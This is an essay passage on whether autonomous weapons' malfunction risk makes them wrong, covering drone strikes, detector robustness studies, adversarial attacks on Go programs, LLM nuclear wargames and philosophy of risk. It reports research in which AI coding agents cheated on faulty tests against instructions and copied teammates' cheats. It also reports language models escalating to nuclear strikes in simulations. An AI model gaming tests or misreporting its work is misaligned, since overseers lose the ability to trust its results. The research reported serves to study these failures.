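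Israeli officials blamed old equipment for the problem in Lebanon. They told Ynetnews that fewer than 15% of the bomblets had failed, that Israel had relied on American stock early in the war, and that it was switching to the M85. Human Rights Watch's *Flooding South Lebanon* supports their point about the American bomblets. It reports that clearance experts estimated an average failure rate of 25% for many of the types used, considerably worse than the M85's. A new design that cuts the rate from 25% to 10% prevents 150,000 duds for every million bomblets fired. King and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from the backup fuse and how much from the M85's age, storage or better manufacture.

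A limit of 1% would have been hard to enforce. Even the large Norwegian test is compatible with a true failure rate from about 0.9% to 1.3%, so it could not settle whether the M85 met the limit on gravel, let alone in a war. Israel fired about four million bomblets of all types into Lebanon, so even a 1% failure rate would have left about 40,000 duds.

The dispute has returned because Lithuania left the convention, citing better safety mechanisms among its reasons. In a preface to the 2025 re-release of Norwegian People's Aid's *M85* (2007), the charity's secretary general, Raymond Johansen, replied that no new cluster munition changes the study's main conclusions. He also answered the objection that all weapons leave duds, noting that at a 10% failure rate, 500 missiles with one warhead each would leave 50 duds, while 500 missiles carrying 950 bomblets each would leave 47,500. He recommends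 using ordinary explosive shells instead, although some of them also fail. The treaty is therefore a good precedent for banning weapons whose malfunctions harm too many people, but not for banning every weapon that could malfunction.

The 10% figure doesn't apply to autonomous weapons. The M85 has a mechanical fuse and usually fails by not exploding, whereas the more worrying failure in an autonomous drone is attacking the wrong target.

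### The drone strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 about six small Russian drones flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city 14 kilometres from the front at that point. One missed the station, hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48. The New York Times investigated the strike and reported in August that software had probably chosen the drone's final target.

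Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that the drones transmitted no radio signals and had video cameras but no antennas through which an operator could steer them. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers inside, which are consumer products costing a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian officials said the computer in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted, so specialists could read its contents. It held pictures of the terrain, which the drone could compare with its camera's view to stay on course, and code for recognising certain kinds of target. Operators had apparently sent the drone to the petrol station and left it to find the propane tanks there.

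The code is the most important evidence of autonomy because, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out, a drone with no antenna might be following a programmed route. But only the Ukrainian side, a party to the war, has examined the code. The Times's reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, and the article does not show the one that killed three people. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, said that if the findings are confirmed, this is the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians.

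It is harder to say whether the drone malfunctioned. If its task was to hit the propane tanks, it failed. The Insider reports that it did not manage to steer round a building near the station. That would be a navigation failure, which could also happen to a drone following a fixed route, and its target-recognition software may have worked properly.

Whether the deaths were an accident depends on what the attackers intended. Blowing up propane tanks at a petrol station in a city is likely to kill civilians. If the Russian operators intended to kill civilians, or did not care whether they did, the fault may have changed only who died. If they meant only to destroy fuel and expected nobody to be nearby, the deaths were unintended. The attack may have been unlawful in either case. The strike is much better evidence that armies use such weapons around civilians than that the weapons select the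 wrong targets.

Ukraine says that Russia has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May and launching them in waves, and that some failed to explode. Nobody has published how many Russia launched or how many hit their targets, so the failure rate is unknown.

### Ukraine's tests and published hit rates

Ukraine has reportedly gone further in at least one experiment. The drone manufacturer Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist in 2026 that a Ukrainian unit had sent ten autonomous quadcopters to the front near Chasiv Yar about two years earlier. According to Watson's *Ukraine*, the drones flew three to five kilometres and after ten minutes switched to a "Terminator mode" to search for and attack targets. They had no radio link and sent back no video. Piloted drones later found what Kokhanovskyy described as a couple of dead soldiers and a destroyed truck.

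Kokhanovskyy supplied the technology but was not at the test, which Kyiv has not confirmed. Even if his account is accurate, it can't provide an error rate, because nobody recorded what most of the ten drones hit or whether any of their victims had been trying to surrender. Kokhanovskyy said that everything in the area would be dead, so there may have been no targets that counted as errors. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that drones without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes an attack hard to check afterwards.

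He also said the army never took the system beyond this one trial. But Ukraine is now testing drones that select their own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea, according to former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov. No deaths from those tests have been reported.

More figures are available for drones whose targets a person chooses. *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones* describes a September 2026 trial to which Ukraine's defence ministry invited seven manufacturers. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Two hits in three attempts counted as a pass, and six manufacturers passed.

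This may be a sensible way to choose a supplier in wartime, but it provides little information about reliability. A drone that hits its target only half the time has a 50% chance of passing. Even three hits out of three would be weak evidence of reliability, as are three nuclear false alarms that did not lead to a launch. The published criteria also included no penalty for attacking the wrong vehicle.

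Other figures measure different things. The ministry said that the number of successful AI-guided strikes had risen tenfold since January, which could mean that the drones had improved or that more were being used. The Ukrainian firm that sells a $150 guidance module claims that it raises hit rates two to five times, but a fivefold rise from 10% would still leave half the drones missing their targets. Ukrinform's *New Ukrainian drone system automates 95% of Shahed interceptions* reports on a system announced by Fedorov. The 95% is the share of the interception process that is automated, not the share of enemy drones destroyed.

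Judging the malfunction argument requires knowing how often autonomous weapons attack people or things their users did not mean to attack. Neither Russia nor Ukraine has published that figure, and hit rates can't substitute for it. A drone that misses a tank may land in an empty field or on a house, and one that hits its target may have targeted a school bus by mistake.

### Machine error and human error

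Critics of the argument say that a weapon's failure rate means little by itself, because soldiers make mistakes too. If an army will attack anyway, they want to know whether an autonomous weapon would kill more people by mistake than the soldiers and piloted weapons it replaces.

Driverless cars show what data are needed to answer such a question. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, analysed more than 270 million miles of driving up to June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The comparison is possible because the miles driven are known for both groups, an injury means the same thing for both, and the roads are similar. Police and insurers also record many crashes independently of the company.

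Even this much driving leaves the rates of the rarest harms uncertain. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than that of American drivers, then about 1.09 per 100 million miles. Waymo's fleet has only recently reached that total.

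Machines with a good average safety record can also share a weakness that the average doesn't show. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a stretch closed for construction and one had tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt, so these incidents would not appear in a count of injury crashes, but the software that all the cars shared had handled the situation badly. The company paused its freeway rides across the country and continued operating in cities, where it had the most evidence of safety. An army could similarly restrict a weapon to the conditions in which it has a good record, though an enemy would have a strong reason to change those conditions.

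There is no comparable data from war, partly because armies don't reliably know when they have killed the wrong people. In August 2021 an American drone crew followed a car through Kabul for hours and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military first said it had stopped a bomb attack, and admitted the mistake only 19 days later, after journalists had investigated. This was a human error in identifying a target, and without the journalists the military might have recorded the strike as a success.

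Official figures can greatly understate how often air strikes kill civilians. For *The Uncounted* (2017), Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq and found that one in five strikes by the American-led coalition had killed civilians. The coalition's own figures implied one in 157. Not all of these deaths were errors, since commanders sometimes expect civilian deaths and attack anyway. But comparing an autonomous drone's true error rate with the coalition's official one would have made human judgement look about 30 times better than it was.

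Fair comparison is also difficult because armies don't assign weapons at random. They have most reason to use autonomous drones where jamming stops piloted ones, and those places may have fewer civilians, or worse visibility, than places where piloted drones still work. The software and the enemy's tactics also change within months. Weapons that keep learning after release would make comparison even harder. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* warns that a certificate based on earlier tests may no longer describe such a weapon.

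One partial remedy would be to run targeting software on piloted drones without letting it fire, and record what it would have attacked. An army could then compare the software's choices with the pilot's in the same conditions. Where they differed, someone would still have to find out which choice was right.

A lower error rate per attack would not necessarily mean fewer deaths. Suppose that piloted drones kill three civilians by mistake in every 100 attacks and autonomous ones kill one. If autonomy makes attacks so cheap and easy that an army carries out 500 instead of 100, the mistaken deaths rise from three to five.

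### Common failures and rare ones

Armies that kept honest records could measure the everyday error rate of a small autonomous drone fairly well. If investigators checked 10,000 attacks and found 100 on wrong targets, they could estimate the rate at between about 0.8% and 1.2% for that version of the drone in that campaign. The main obstacles are secrecy and the danger of visiting the attack sites, as they were with cluster munitions until the fighting in Lebanon stopped.

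Those 10,000 attacks would provide much less evidence about the risk of a correlated failure if its trigger, such as an unusual signal, never occurred during the campaign.

No accidental nuclear explosion has been recorded since 1945. If the yearly chance of one had been constant, 81 years without one would rule out only a chance above about 3.6% a year at the 95% confidence level, or one explosion every 28 years on average. The true figure may be far lower. Showing from experience alone that it is below 0.1% a year would take about 3,000 years without such an explosion.

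## Experiments on AI in military and adversarial settings

Researchers can study rare failures before they happen in war by training a system, changing one condition, such as the weather or the opponent's strategy, and measuring how much worse it performs. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argue that even rigorously tested weapons may behave unpredictably and harmfully in real conditions. They ran no experiments themselves. Other researchers have tested parts of this claim on image recognisers, game-playing programs and language models, but none tested a complete weapon.

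### Image recognition in new conditions

A drone that selects its own targets needs software to recognise them. Developers train this software on labelled pictures. It learns whatever visual features separate the labels in those pictures, and some of those features may be missing on the battlefield. *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024), a review of 45 studies of autonomous weapons, describes such software as "brittle" because it struggles with tasks only slightly different from those it was built for.

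Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, measured how camouflage affects object detection. Working mainly at the Dutch research organisation TNO, they trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of uncamouflaged military vehicle, then tested it on real photographs of vehicles under foliage, netting and other coverings. Camouflage cut the detector's mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 for how well it finds, locates and identifies objects, from 86.6 to 56.8. Most of the vehicles were still clearly visible, so the main difficulty was telling similar types apart. The test included both the Leopard 2 tank, which Ukraine uses, and the T-90, which Russia uses, and in a weapon that kind of error could kill friendly soldiers.

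The team then had an image-editing AI add artificial camouflage to some of the training pictures. This raised the score on real camouflage to 69.9, recovering a little under half the loss, and did not reduce the score on uncamouflaged vehicles. The test used only 303 camouflaged images, taken close up from the ground, and one type of detector, so the exact figures may not apply to a drone's view from above.

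Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Distribution Shift*, tested object detectors on aerial images of a simulated city. They trained one detector on clear-weather images and tested it on mixtures of rain, snow, fog, dust and falling leaves. In clear weather, 75% of its detections were correct, and it found 62% of the objects present. In the worst of three mixed-weather tests, those figures fell to 16% and 14%. Detectors trained on bad-weather images did better, but at most 46% of their detections were correct in the same test.

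The team also tried a partial remedy, a set of learned rules for discarding doubtful detections. These rules raised the share of correct detections from 16% to 54%, and the detector still found 13% of the objects. The equivalent in a weapon would be to hold fire on doubtful detections. That would prevent many mistakes, but nearly half of the remaining detections would be wrong.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) tested how well AI can spot drones from the ground, as an air-defence camera would, by adding ten levels of artificial fog to real video. On a lenient version of the precision score, a detector trained in clear weather fell from 95.6 to 4.8 in the thickest fog. Training on foggy images raised the score in moderate fog from 22.9 to 82.9, but the detector still failed in the thickest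 fog. The artificial fog was densest in the middle of the image, where most of the drones were, and evenly spread fog impaired detection less.

The detector failed mainly by missing drones. An air defence system that fails to detect an attacker lets it through, as the Patriot did at Dhahran. An attack drone that fails to detect its target may fly on, which is far less dangerous than attacking a bus. Two systems with the same drop in score can therefore pose very different risks to civilians.

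An AI model's accuracy on real war footage can vary a lot from one video to the next. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) tested a general-purpose model on 289 pictures of vehicles from three public videos filmed in Ukraine. It classified 81% correctly in the first video, 45% in the second and 88% in the third. Nobody had trained the model specifically for this task, so a weapon's software should do better. But a developer who had tested the model only on the first and third videos would have had no warning that its accuracy could drop so low. Developers of landmine detectors face a similar problem. According to *SULAND v2* (2026), existing image collections do not systematically test how changes in conditions such as soil, vegetation or season affect detection.

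### Deliberate deception

Enemies can also camouflage a vehicle to fool detection software. In *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026), camouflage digitally added to pictures of vehicles cut one detector's score from 99.5% to 38.2% across a range of backgrounds and weather.

Physical objects have proved less effective than edited pictures at deceiving aerial recognition. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) designed decals for vehicle roofs using only colours that a printer could reproduce. They predicted a success rate of about 12% from simulations, but detected no effect when they photographed printed decals. The physical test was too small to rule out the predicted rate, since its results were compatible with any success rate up to 13.3%. Earlier researchers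 whom they cite also found it harder to deceive aerial recognition with real objects.

An attacker may not need to know anything about camera software to fool it. Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, studied uncrewed attack boats approaching a port. In digital tests, patterned patches on the hull hid a boat from the software in up to 29% of attempts, but none of the 420 configurations made a hostile boat look like a harmless one. Disguising the boat as a fishing boat, as Houthi forces have done in the Red Sea, could make it look harmless without any special pattern.

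Reifschneider therefore proposed checking whether a boat moves like the type it appears to be. To test this, he replaced the last part of real vessels' recorded tracks with simulated attacks. When boats that looked like pleasure craft headed straight for the port at 15 to 20 knots, a check on how fast they were approaching it caught 94% to 95% of them. Combined with a check on speed alone, it raised false alarms on 4.9% of harmless traffic and 12.3% of recreational craft.

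These may be acceptable rates for alerting a guard, who can look again or send a patrol boat. But if an autonomous weapon fired at every alarm, it would attack about 123 of every 1,000 innocent pleasure craft that approached. Its owners could raise the threshold, but then more disguised attackers would get through.

### The Go program that lost to a weak player

Computers have played the board game Go better than any human for years. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. This program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it did not play Go well.

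The attacker's main tactic was to let KataGo build a ring of stones and then surround the ring. KataGo treated the stones as safe until it was too late to save them. Amateurs can easily learn to avoid this mistake, and human experts who had studied the tactic used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help. The attack also worked against other superhuman Go programs that the attacker had never played. A military that buys two different drone designs may therefore still find the same fault in both.

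Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three repairs:

1. KataGo's developers had added examples of the attack to its training. The new version never lost to the original attacker. But when the researchers trained that attacker further, its win rate rose from 0% to 92%, and this took only 8% of the computing power spent on the defence. They also trained a separate attacker that won 91% of games with a different trick.
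2. The researchers ran nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo learned to resist them. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, still won 81% of games when KataGo used a moderate amount of search before each move.
3. They built a strong Go program around a different type of neural network. Variants of the ring attack beat it too.

The repairs helped somewhat. When the researchers let the May 2024 version of KataGo search very deeply before each move, their best attacking program won only 56% of games, which is still surprisingly high for a program that would lose to a competent amateur.

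Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, in which these programs learn by playing against copies of themselves. A program that trains only this way may never meet the odd strategies that would expose its mistakes. Weapons software trained mostly in simulation could have the same problem.

The attackers could consult KataGo's neural network as often as they liked, which an enemy in war may not be able to do with a weapon's software. But an enemy who captured a drone with an unencrypted computer, as Ukrainian officials say they did in Zaporizhzhia, might be able to copy its software and practise against it. In other ways a Go program should be easier to defend than a weapon, because the rules are fixed, both sides see the whole board and the attacker has only a few hundred possible moves each turn. The experiments are strong evidence that high average skill can coexist with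 severe failures that ordinary play seldom reveals, but weaker evidence that any particular weapon has a flaw this easy to exploit.

### Simulated crises

Other experiments test how machines behave when two sides confront each other. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the RAND Corporation described a wargame set in a future East Asia where autonomous weapons were common. The human players switched their forces to more autonomous settings to show resolve, and the speed of the machines then led to escalation that the players had not intended, although one game does not show how likely this is.

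In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues simulated eight countries dealing with one another over 14 turns. In each simulation, a single language model controlled all eight countries. All five models they tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they launched nuclear weapons. These models are now several generations old.

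In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a longer and more detailed simulation with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each of 21 games, two models led rival nuclear powers. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

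At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight concession options. When one side took a nuclear step, such as a threat or a strike, the other reduced its level of force only 25% of the time.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but a model deliberately chose it only once. In the other two cases, a rule that Payne had added to represent accidents turned a lesser action into all-out war. The rule had a small probability of replacing a model's action with a more extreme one, and the opponent could not tell that the change was unintended. Even so, 86% of games had at least one accident. Because Payne chose the probability and the rule itself caused the escalation, the two cases provide no evidence about how often real accidents would lead to all-out war.

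The obvious criticism is that a game prompt differs from a command system. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial. The games had winners and losers, and some prompts presented a leader with an opportunity that might never come again. A model may have responded as if the crisis were a strategy game with nuclear weapons as pieces to use. A real nuclear order also has to pass through people who can refuse it, as it would have during the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions.

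The criticism is convincing about the 95% figure, which should not be read as a forecast. It applies less to models that advise officials, since a leader under pressure might follow a persuasively argued recommendation. Payne also reports on another 2024 experiment, by Max Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models responded more aggressively than national-security experts to a simulated crisis between the United States and China and were very sensitive to how the researchers framed it.

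Payne's comparison of games with and without deadlines is more useful for judging the malfunction argument. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the games without a deadline and in every game that had one. Someone who had tested the model only without deadlines would have thought it cautious. The deadline may not fully explain the difference, because the games with deadlines also had different plots, and there were only a few games of each kind. Even so, the result is a good reason not to assume that a model will behave in a new situation as it did in its tests.

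### Whether copies fail independently

If copies of a program fail independently, testing them one at a time shows roughly how many will fail in a large group. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested this assumption in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents, language models that could read files and write and run code. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests of its answer was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. Agents had instructions not to bypass the tests and to report a task they could not complete.

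Among agents working alone, 7% cheated, for example by writing code that returned the answer the faulty test expected. Vaid then put agents in teams that could read one another's earlier work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. To check that the cheat itself was responsible, Vaid also planted cheats in the record. A single accepted cheat raised the rate from 44% to 96% in the model he used most. The starting rate was higher in this experiment because the instructions said that any code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

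An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw those cheats cheated anyway. Vaid also planted one cheater in each network of 256 agents, where every agent saw the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The overall share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings.

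Testing these agents one at a time would have badly underestimated how many cheated as a group. One agent's failure also triggered the next agent's, whereas in the usual kind of correlated failure every copy meets the same trigger.

It is uncertain how far this applies to weapons. Vaid's agents copied a way round an impossible programming task, but most of today's autonomous drones have no comparable way to learn from one another. The risk would be greater in a swarm whose members shared their judgements. If one drone labelled a bus as a troop carrier and the others trusted the label, they might all attack it. Vaid did not test such a swarm. The cheating was also limited among his agents, since all those in the large networks followed the rules when they moved on to a second problem.

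### Evidence that would weaken the argument

The malfunction argument would be weaker if failures became steadily fewer and less severe from one version of a weapon to the next. To show this, testers would have to try every version in the same range of conditions, let attackers look for new weaknesses each time, and record what each mistaken shot would have hit. Repeating old attacks would not be enough. KataGo's developers had already passed that test, since the original attacker could no longer win a game.

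Some results suggest improvement. Extra training made image recognisers much better at handling camouflage and moderate fog, and KataGo became harder to beat. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tested language models on military decisions over 14 simulated turns. LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on purely civilian targets per simulation, compared with 1.50 for GPT-4o and 0.90 for Gemini-2.5. But different companies made these models, so the differences may not reflect progress over time. The averages were also uncertain, and only the gap between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 was clearly larger than chance would explain.

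Vaid's experiments compare several models from one company, OpenAI. One accepted cheat raised the rate of cheating from 9% to 86% in the older GPT-4.1. In two versions of the newer GPT-5.6, it rose from 17% to 58% and from 44% to 96%, so the newer generation was not consistently safer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, though its true cheating rate could still be as high as about 3.5%. Vaid notes that another group had found an earlier version, Opus 4.7, far more likely to copy cheats than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic may have fixed the problem between versions, or the two sets of tests may have been too different to compare.

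Most of these experiments count errors without measuring how much harm each would do. For example, an army's drones might attack ten wrong vehicles a month, in separate incidents, until an update reduces the errors to one faulty decision a year. If that decision causes a thousand drones to each attack a wrong vehicle, wrong attacks rise from 120 a year to 1,000.

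## Whether a small chance of mass death is enough to make a weapon wrong

Every complex weapon has some chance of malfunctioning and killing people nobody meant to kill. Concluding that it is therefore wrong to build such a weapon requires a moral rule about risk. Philosophers and engineers have proposed several rules, which can lead to opposite conclusions about the same weapon.

### A ban on all risk

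The strictest rule is that nobody may do anything that has any chance of killing an innocent person. Under this rule, building a weapon is wrong because there is always some chance of a fatal malfunction, and better engineering can't reduce that chance to exactly zero.

But almost everything people do carries some risk of killing someone. An airliner may crash into a house, and smoke from a coal-fired power station may give someone a fatal disease. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson points out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004) that anyone who drives through a town slightly raises the risk of death for the people who live there. A right never to be exposed to any risk would, he writes, "make human society impossible". It would also rule out every weapon under human control, since soldiers with rifles and drone pilots sometimes kill the wrong people. A pacifist could welcome that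 result, but would still have to explain why airliners are allowed.

One possible explanation is that passengers choose to fly, but the people in the house did not choose the risk. Another is that weapons are made to kill, so a fault in one is more likely to be fatal. That is a good reason to demand more reliability from a weapon, but it does not explain why a one-in-a-trillion chance of an accidental death would be wrong in a weapon and acceptable in an aircraft.

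The same difficulty affects any absolute moral rule, meaning one that holds whatever the consequences. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, imagine a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot him, but nobody on the slope can tell whether he is doing it on purpose. If he is, shooting him may be legitimate defence. If he has no idea what he is about to cause, he is innocent, and an absolute rule against intentionally killing innocent people forbids shooting him.

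Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers how an absolute rule could apply to acts that only risk breaking it. If the rule applies whenever there is any chance of breaking it, it forbids far too much. For instance, a court that must never punish an innocent person could never convict anyone. If it applies only when a person is certain of breaking it, it hardly ever applies, because people are almost never certain. The remaining option is to set a probability above which the rule applies, but this also has problems.

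Many people who believe in absolute rules limit them to what a person intends. On this view a pilot must never aim at civilians, but may sometimes bomb a military target knowing that civilians nearby could die. Huemer reports Smith and Jackson's objection that people can't be completely certain even of their own intentions. The malfunction argument has a simpler problem, which is that nobody intends a malfunction, so an absolute ban on intentionally killing innocent people does not cover accidental deaths. The argument needs a rule about risk, and any workable rule has to allow some risk.

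### Expected harm

The standard formula for risk, probability multiplied by consequences, gives a weapon's expected harm, or its average toll over a very long time.

Suppose an autonomous sentry gun has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of killing five people by mistake. Its expected toll is 0.005 deaths a year, or one every 200 years. Now suppose a nuclear launch system has a one-in-a-million chance each year of starting an accidental war that kills a hundred million people. Its expected toll is 100 deaths a year. Although the gun is a thousand times more likely to go wrong, the launch system's expected toll is 20,000 times higher.

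To make the launch system as safe as the gun by this measure, engineers would have to cut its yearly chance of failure to one in 20 billion. Confirming this from experience alone, at the usual 95% confidence, would take about 60 billion years without an accident, which is more than four times the age of the universe.

Expected harm alone does not make either weapon wrong, because a weapon may also prevent deaths. If the gun saves one guard's life every ten years, it saves 20 times as many people as it kills. If the launch system deters enemies and so lowers the yearly chance of an equally deadly deliberate war by one in 100,000, it saves an average of 1,000 lives a year, ten times as many as it kills. If it lowers that chance by only one in ten million, it saves an average of ten lives a year and kills 100 people. Nobody can measure the effect of deterrence nearly this precisely.

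Hansson doubts that averages are a good guide to very rare disasters. If compulsory seat belts reduce a region's expected road deaths from 400 a year to 300, about 100 more people will actually survive each year, because there are enough accidents for chance to even out. A nuclear launch system, by contrast, would kill nobody in almost every year, and after one failure there might be no later years over which the deaths could average out. Hansson notes that the Pentagon nevertheless used secret numerical values for an accidental nuclear strike, and for failing to respond to an attack, when it designed its command-and-control equipment.

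This objection removes the usual reason for relying on expected harm, but it doesn't show how much weight to give a one-in-a-million chance of a hundred million deaths. Hansson's other objection is more useful for judging weapons. He imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. A repairman can stop it but has a 90% chance of dying. If the managers release the gas instead, each of 10,000 neighbours has a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying, so the expected toll is about ten deaths. Sending the repairman has the lower expected harm, but Hansson thinks a rational person might refuse to send him because it would be unfair to him. Adding up expected deaths leaves out who is likely to die. With weapons, the builder's side usually gets the protection while civilians elsewhere bear much of the risk.

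### A limit on acceptable risk

Another approach limits how much risk any one person may face. According to Hansson, the most common proposals treat a risk of death as negligible if it is below one in 100,000 or one in a million. He stresses that people do accept risks at these levels, but that nobody has shown scientifically that they should.

Such a limit can reverse the ranking of the two imaginary weapons. Suppose the sentry gun stands beside a village of 500 people. Each villager has a one-in-100,000 chance of being a victim in any year, which adds up to one in 5,000 over 20 years, well above the limit. The launch system could kill a hundred million of the world's eight billion people. If everyone is equally exposed, each person's risk is one in 80 million a year, or about one in a million over an 80-year life, which just about meets the limit.

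This strange result arises because a limit on individual risk doesn't account for how many people would die together. The result also depends on who counts as exposed. If all the victims came from countries with a combined population of 400 million, each person there would face a lifetime risk of about one in 50,000, which is too high by either standard. Some safety rules account for the number of deaths by setting stricter limits on larger accidents. Dutch guidelines for dangerous industrial sites, for example, have called for accidents that kill 100 people to be a hundred times rarer than accidents that kill ten. Such a rule would be far stricter for the launch system than for the gun.

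Probability limits also work poorly for large numbers of weapons. Suppose a government approves any weapon whose yearly chance of a fatal malfunction is no more than one in a thousand. If it buys a thousand weapons at that limit and they fail independently, there is about a 63% chance that at least one will kill someone within a year. Huemer shows that a probability limit can permit each of two acts but forbid doing both.

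The government could apply its limit to the whole arsenal instead. The same weapon would then be acceptable in a small army and unacceptable in a large one, and ten governments could each stay within the limit while the world exceeded it. Regulators of food and aircraft accept this kind of arbitrariness, but it is hard to claim that a weapon is wrong in itself when its wrongness depends on a number somebody chose.

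### What each exposed person could reject

Hansson proposes that everyone has a right not to be put in danger by others, but that this right can be overridden. If only a benefit to the person endangered could override it, cars would be illegal, because a pedestrian gains nothing from a particular stranger's drive to work. But she may gain from a system in which everyone, including her, is free to drive. Similarly, someone who lives near one factory may use the products of another factory far away.

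Hansson therefore suggests that nobody should be exposed to a risk unless it is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. He added "equitable" to exclude a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside that society.

He was writing about technology in general, but opponents of these weapons can use his rule to give a better answer about airliners. A family living under a flight path can fly too, and aviation safety rules exist partly to protect them. When a state aims weapons at a foreign city, the people there usually get nothing in return and have no say in how reliable the weapons must be. They could reasonably reject a level of risk that they would accept from an airport. Opponents can therefore object to the weapons but accept aircraft, without demanding that either be perfectly safe.

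It doesn't condemn every weapon, though. The people most likely to be hit by a faulty air-defence missile are often the people the system protects. Defenders of nuclear deterrence could add that citizens of rival countries also benefit if nuclear weapons prevent another world war. That defence depends on the factual question of whether nuclear weapons do prevent such a war, and it leaves open whether the benefit is shared fairly.

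### Tolerances for killer robots

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use similar reasoning to defend some autonomous weapons. They borrow an engineering idea they call the tolerance level, which is how reliable a system is required to be. A bridge might have to stand for 100 years, at temperatures from −20 °C to 50 °C, under vehicles of up to five tons. If a once-in-300-years flood destroys it, the deaths may be nobody's fault, because the money for a stronger bridge could have done more good elsewhere.

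For some products, one failure is weak evidence that the product is unsafe. Simpson and Müller give the example of the malaria drug mefloquine, which can cause hallucinations. If the tolerance is one patient in 1,000, a single case does not show whether the drug meets it. They think the same could be true of a weapon, and that in principle it might be permissible to use a robot that attacks one civilian for every 100 combatants.

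Simpson and Müller set two conditions for an autonomous weapon. It must put the enemy country's civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and the risk must be as low as technology allows. Many military ethicists debate whether an army may put foreign civilians in more danger to protect its own soldiers. Simpson and Müller assume it may not, which makes their test harder to pass.

They mainly argue against the view that it is unfair to remove soldiers from danger while leaving civilians exposed. In reply, they adapt an example from the philosopher James Lenman. Twenty million people each have a one-in-500,000 chance of dying, so about 40 will die. One policy would halve everyone's risk, leaving 20 deaths. Another would almost eliminate the risk for 19 million people but make it five times as high for the other million, leaving 11 deaths. Lenman's example is meant to show that the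 lower total does not justify the second policy, because it would sacrifice the million people for the others.

Simpson and Müller compare autonomous weapons to a third policy, which removes the risk for ten million people and halves it for the other ten million. The benefits are unequal, but everyone is safer. They also compare the weapons to a dam. The dam creates a new danger for the villagers below, who might drown if it burst, but they are better off if floods used to kill more of them.

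They favoured regulating the weapons rather than banning them, and expected weapons to pass this test first in places with few civilians, such as under water or in air combat. They also suggested border patrols that would attack only armoured vehicles and artillery, which have distinctive shapes and heat signatures. The later experiments on camouflage make these patrols look riskier than they did in 2015.

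*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) goes further and argues that states are obliged to deploy autonomous weapons once these follow the laws of war as well as the average human-operated system. Its reason is that fewer soldiers would then suffer psychological harm or bear guilt for killing. But if the weapons only match human performance, civilians gain nothing, so Simpson and Müller's first condition is not met.

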